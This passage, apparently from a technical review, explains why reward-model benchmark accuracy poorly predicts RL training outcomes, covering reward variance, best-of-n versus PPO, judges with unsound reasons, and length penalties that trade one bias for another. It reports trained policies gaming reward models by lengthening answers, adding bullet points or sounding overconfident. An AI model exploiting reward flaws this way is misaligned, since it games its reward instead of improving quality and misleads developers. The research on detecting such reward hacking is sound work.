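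share of possible gain = (true score after optimising the proxy − starting true score) / (true score after optimising the truth − starting true score)

They used two kinds of optimisation, best-of-n sampling and PPO. PPO is a policy-gradient method that repeatedly samples answers and adjusts the policy to make those with above-average scores more likely. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and the share of possible gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but models of similar accuracy could produce quite different ones.

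Accuracy would be enough if a reward model's only fault were independent, normally distributed error. Wen and colleagues solved their equations for this case numerically, but they simplify to

gain in quality / gain in score = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

At an accuracy of 75%, quality would rise half as fast as the score, and at 90%, about 90% as fast. Some of the real results were far from this curve. When one model was used as the truth, the true score hardly fell under strong selection, but with another it fell for nearly all the proxies, including some of similar accuracy. The reward models' errors must therefore have had some other structure that accuracy doesn't capture.

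Using five answers per prompt in the test instead of two raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Taking the test answers from the policy itself did not consistently improve the correlation. However, the ten reward models differed mainly in how many wrong labels were in their training data, so a model that did well on one set of answers probably did well on the others too.

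### An accurate reward can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy-gradient training also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a policy writes three answers to a prompt, each a third of the time, and a developer can choose between two reward models.

| Answer | True quality | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
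| Middling | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Good | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly, and model B ranks two of them correctly. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, which determines its probability. Training changes the logit at a rate of

probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

For the good answer, this value is 0.003 with model A and 0.2 with model B. At the start of training, the average true quality rises 40 times as fast with model B as with model A, although B is less accurate.

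In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers. It is 0.00007 for model A and 0.19 for model B. They prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold.

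Multiplying model A's scores by 50 would make the policy learn faster from it than from the other model here, so Razin and colleagues put all rewards on the same scale before comparing them. A common scale doesn't solve the problem when most of a reward model's range separates answers that the policy almost never writes.

In their main experiment, they treated a larger reward model's scores as the true scores and trained five reward models on its preferences. The training pairs came from the policy's own answers, from other models' answers, or from a mixture. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six, with the larger model for comparison.

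| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

A 2.8-billion-parameter model improved its true score more slowly when trained against the perfectly accurate reward with small gaps than when trained against less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training against one imperfect reward model raised the true score more than training on the true score directly. With longer training, the true score levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could fall.

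Across the six reward models, the early gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial sixth model, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy isn't always negatively related to the gain. The best predictor, at 0.94, was an average of variance and accuracy. They also found that variance alone isn't enough. Of four publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score during training, but it was inaccurate, so the true score did not rise to match. The best of the four also depended on the starting policy, so no single ranking could have been right for every policy.

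Some ranking errors even help training. Model B mistakenly scored the middling answer below the poor one. Suppose the policy writes the poor answer 50% of the time, the middling one 45% and the good one 5%. If training uses the true quality as the reward, the middling answer's logit rises almost three times as fast as the good one's (0.101 against 0.036), because the policy writes it more often. If the reward for the middling answer is 0 instead, its logit falls and only the good answer's rises. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that middling answers can delay training for an arbitrarily long time. They also adjusted ranking accuracy to account for how much each error harms training. The adjusted versions usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

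### Best-of-n results and policy-gradient results

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested their benchmark against both uses of a reward model. It has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users, in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five of these, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

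In the best-of-n test, 113 reward models chose among 16 generated answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers it chose.

They then trained a policy with PPO against each of 17 reward models. The reward models that scored lowest on the benchmark tended to produce weaker policies. But reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, so the benchmark was of little use for choosing between them.

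Some top-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These came from a different starting model than the policy did, or had been trained on a different mixture of prompts. The same mismatches did not spoil the best-of-n results. Malik and colleagues found a similar contrast with other benchmarks. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the published reward model directly.

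The result reported for each PPO run is from the best version of the policy saved during training, over a variety of settings. This is a fair way to measure what a reward model can achieve, but it would not show if a policy improved at first and then got much worse.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a collapse. It compares two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks were nearly equal.

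| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons | 20% to 40% | 37% to 62% |

Each judge supplied the reward for training a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction-following and general conversation, but the average performance of the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

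Lai and colleagues think the difference comes from the reasons that the judges write before their verdicts. A judge may correctly prefer a comforting reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply has bullet points. This counts as correct on a fixed pair, but during training the policy can earn the reward by adding bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons, and counted a choice as fully correct only if both the choice and the reasons were right. This stricter score correlated with the performance of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

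Much of that contrast comes from RRM-32B. Across the other six judges, the published results give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. A developer needs to identify a judge that ruins a policy, but a single case can't show how reliably the stricter score would do so. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same model family as the policy, and Malik and colleagues' results suggest this may have helped it.

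*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that using a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness. Training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

### A length penalty with side effects

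Developers often try to correct a bias, such as one toward length, once they find it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that correcting one bias can make the policy exploit another, and that benchmarks can't show when this has happened.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, for 600 steps with GRPO, another policy-gradient method. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest score in Malik and colleagues' comparison on RewardBench 2. They subtracted a penalty for length:

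reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained with four random seeds for each value, 12 runs in all. The table compares the averages with no penalty and with the strongest penalty.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answers (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | unchanged | unchanged |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
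| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers by a sixth, as intended. But the policy also got many more open questions wrong while stating higher confidence, and its confidence predicted its correctness less well. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success. The policy's tendency to give in to users did not change significantly.

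Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. The evidence for how it did so is less direct. Lamparth and colleagues point out that caveats use tokens and that reward models already score hedged answers lower. With λ at 8, deleting a ten-token caveat gains 0.8 points, plus anything the reward model adds for sounding certain. This could explain the rise in confidence, but the loss of accuracy may have another cause, such as shorter answers leaving less room for reasoning.

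### Why benchmark scores can't settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues define reward bias substitution as a correction that shifts the policy towards another irrelevant feature without improving the true reward. They prove that no score calculated on a fixed audit distribution can always distinguish this from a successful correction, even if the benchmark includes the true reward of every answer.

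The proof keeps the benchmark, the reward model, the correction and the true reward the same, and changes only the starting policy. Training with a KL penalty of strength β ideally leads to a policy in which

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The result of training therefore depends on which answers the starting policy tends to write, and a benchmark made of other models' answers doesn't measure that.

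As a simplified example, suppose the true reward is correctness, the reward model's score is correctness + 0.5 × length, and the correction removes the length term. Let β be 1, and let length, confidence and correctness be normally distributed in the starting policy's answers, each with a variance of 1. The formula implies that the correction changes each feature's average by −0.5 times its correlation with length. The table applies this to four starting policies.

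| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | Successful correction |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | Improvement with a new bias |
| −0.4 | 0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | Overcorrection |

In the two middle rows, the starting policy's shorter answers sound more confident, so making answers shorter also makes them sound more confident. The reward model gives confidence no weight in this example. Every benchmark score is the same in all four rows because the benchmark's answers and their rewards are the same.

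The theorem shows that such cases exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. Benchmarks can still be informative, as the correlation of 0.87 with best-of-n results shows. The theorem also concerns benchmarks that don't change with the starting policy. An evaluator who collected answers from the starting policy could measure the correlations in the table, although a sample might contain few answers like those that strong optimisation would produce.

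A second theorem shows that evaluators can identify the right row directly by training one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected one, then comparing the two policies' true reward and the average of each irrelevant feature. In practice, this is difficult because they have to list the features in advance and find a substitute for the true reward, such as the share of correct answers. They can still miss changes in features they didn't list.

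### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough evidence to establish a successful correction.

For five of the methods, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two the evidence comes from tests by Lamparth and colleagues. Another 12 papers measured the trained or selected outputs and found an improvement, but did not report what happened to a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the true reward of a policy's outputs. None of the 30 papers measured confidence in those outputs, although a length penalty is likely to affect it. Many of the corrections may have worked despite these missing measurements.

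A correction for length bias can work on pooled answers and still leave a bias among answers to the same prompt. In one of the repeated tests, Lamparth and colleagues applied a method that Huang and colleagues published in 2025, which estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend, to five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to all prompts. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this correlation was larger in size than the original one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers after the correction, the four strongest by more than before.

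On AlpacaEval, the length-corrected win rate of the selected answers fell for two reward models and rose for two others. On GSM8K, accuracy dropped by 3.6 points for one reward model. Judged by the pooled correlation alone, all of these would have been successes.

### How to test a reward by using it

These results suggest a procedure for choosing a reward model or checking a correction to one:

1. Choose at least two starting policies from different model families, including the one that will be trained in practice.
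2. Optimise each policy against both the old reward and the new one, with the same settings and several random seeds.
3. Give the resulting policies new prompts and measure correctness, length, stated confidence and agreement with the user. Correctness needs open questions as well as multiple choice, and confidence needs comparing with whether the answers are right.
4. Compare the changes with the differences between seeds, and reject a new reward that lowers correctness or makes another feature worse.

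Lamparth and colleagues recommend two policies because they obtain all four outcomes in their proof by changing only the starting policy. Agreement with the user belongs on the list because it can be linked to length. They examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A correction that shortens answers could therefore make some policies more likely to agree with the user, although this didn't happen in the GRPO experiment.

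Recording the variance of the scores on each policy's answers also makes sense and requires no training. Corrections often change the scale of the scores, and scale affects training but not accuracy. For example, doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving the KL penalty.

The main disadvantage is the amount of training and grading required. Two policies, two rewards and four seeds require 16 training runs, and the evaluator then has to grade the answers from all of them. Best-of-n takes much less compute because the evaluator can generate one set of answers and score it with every reward model. Malik and colleagues could therefore test 113 reward models with best-of-n but only 17 with PPO. Lamparth and colleagues' procedure allows either best-of-n or a short training run.

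However, best-of-n misses some of the problems in this section. It uses only the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a policy will learn slowly from a reward model. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n, but in Razin and colleagues' experiment, a policy learned more slowly from one than from less accurate models. Best-of-n also leaves the policy unchanged, so it can select only from what the policy already writes. If one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model, a sample of 16 will include such an answer about once in 600 prompts, whereas training can make such answers common. Best-of-n also did not reveal the mismatches between reward model and policy that led to poor results in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs.

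A developer with a limited budget can use a benchmark to discard weak reward models, use best-of-n sampling on the intended policy to compare the rest, and save full training for the last two or three.
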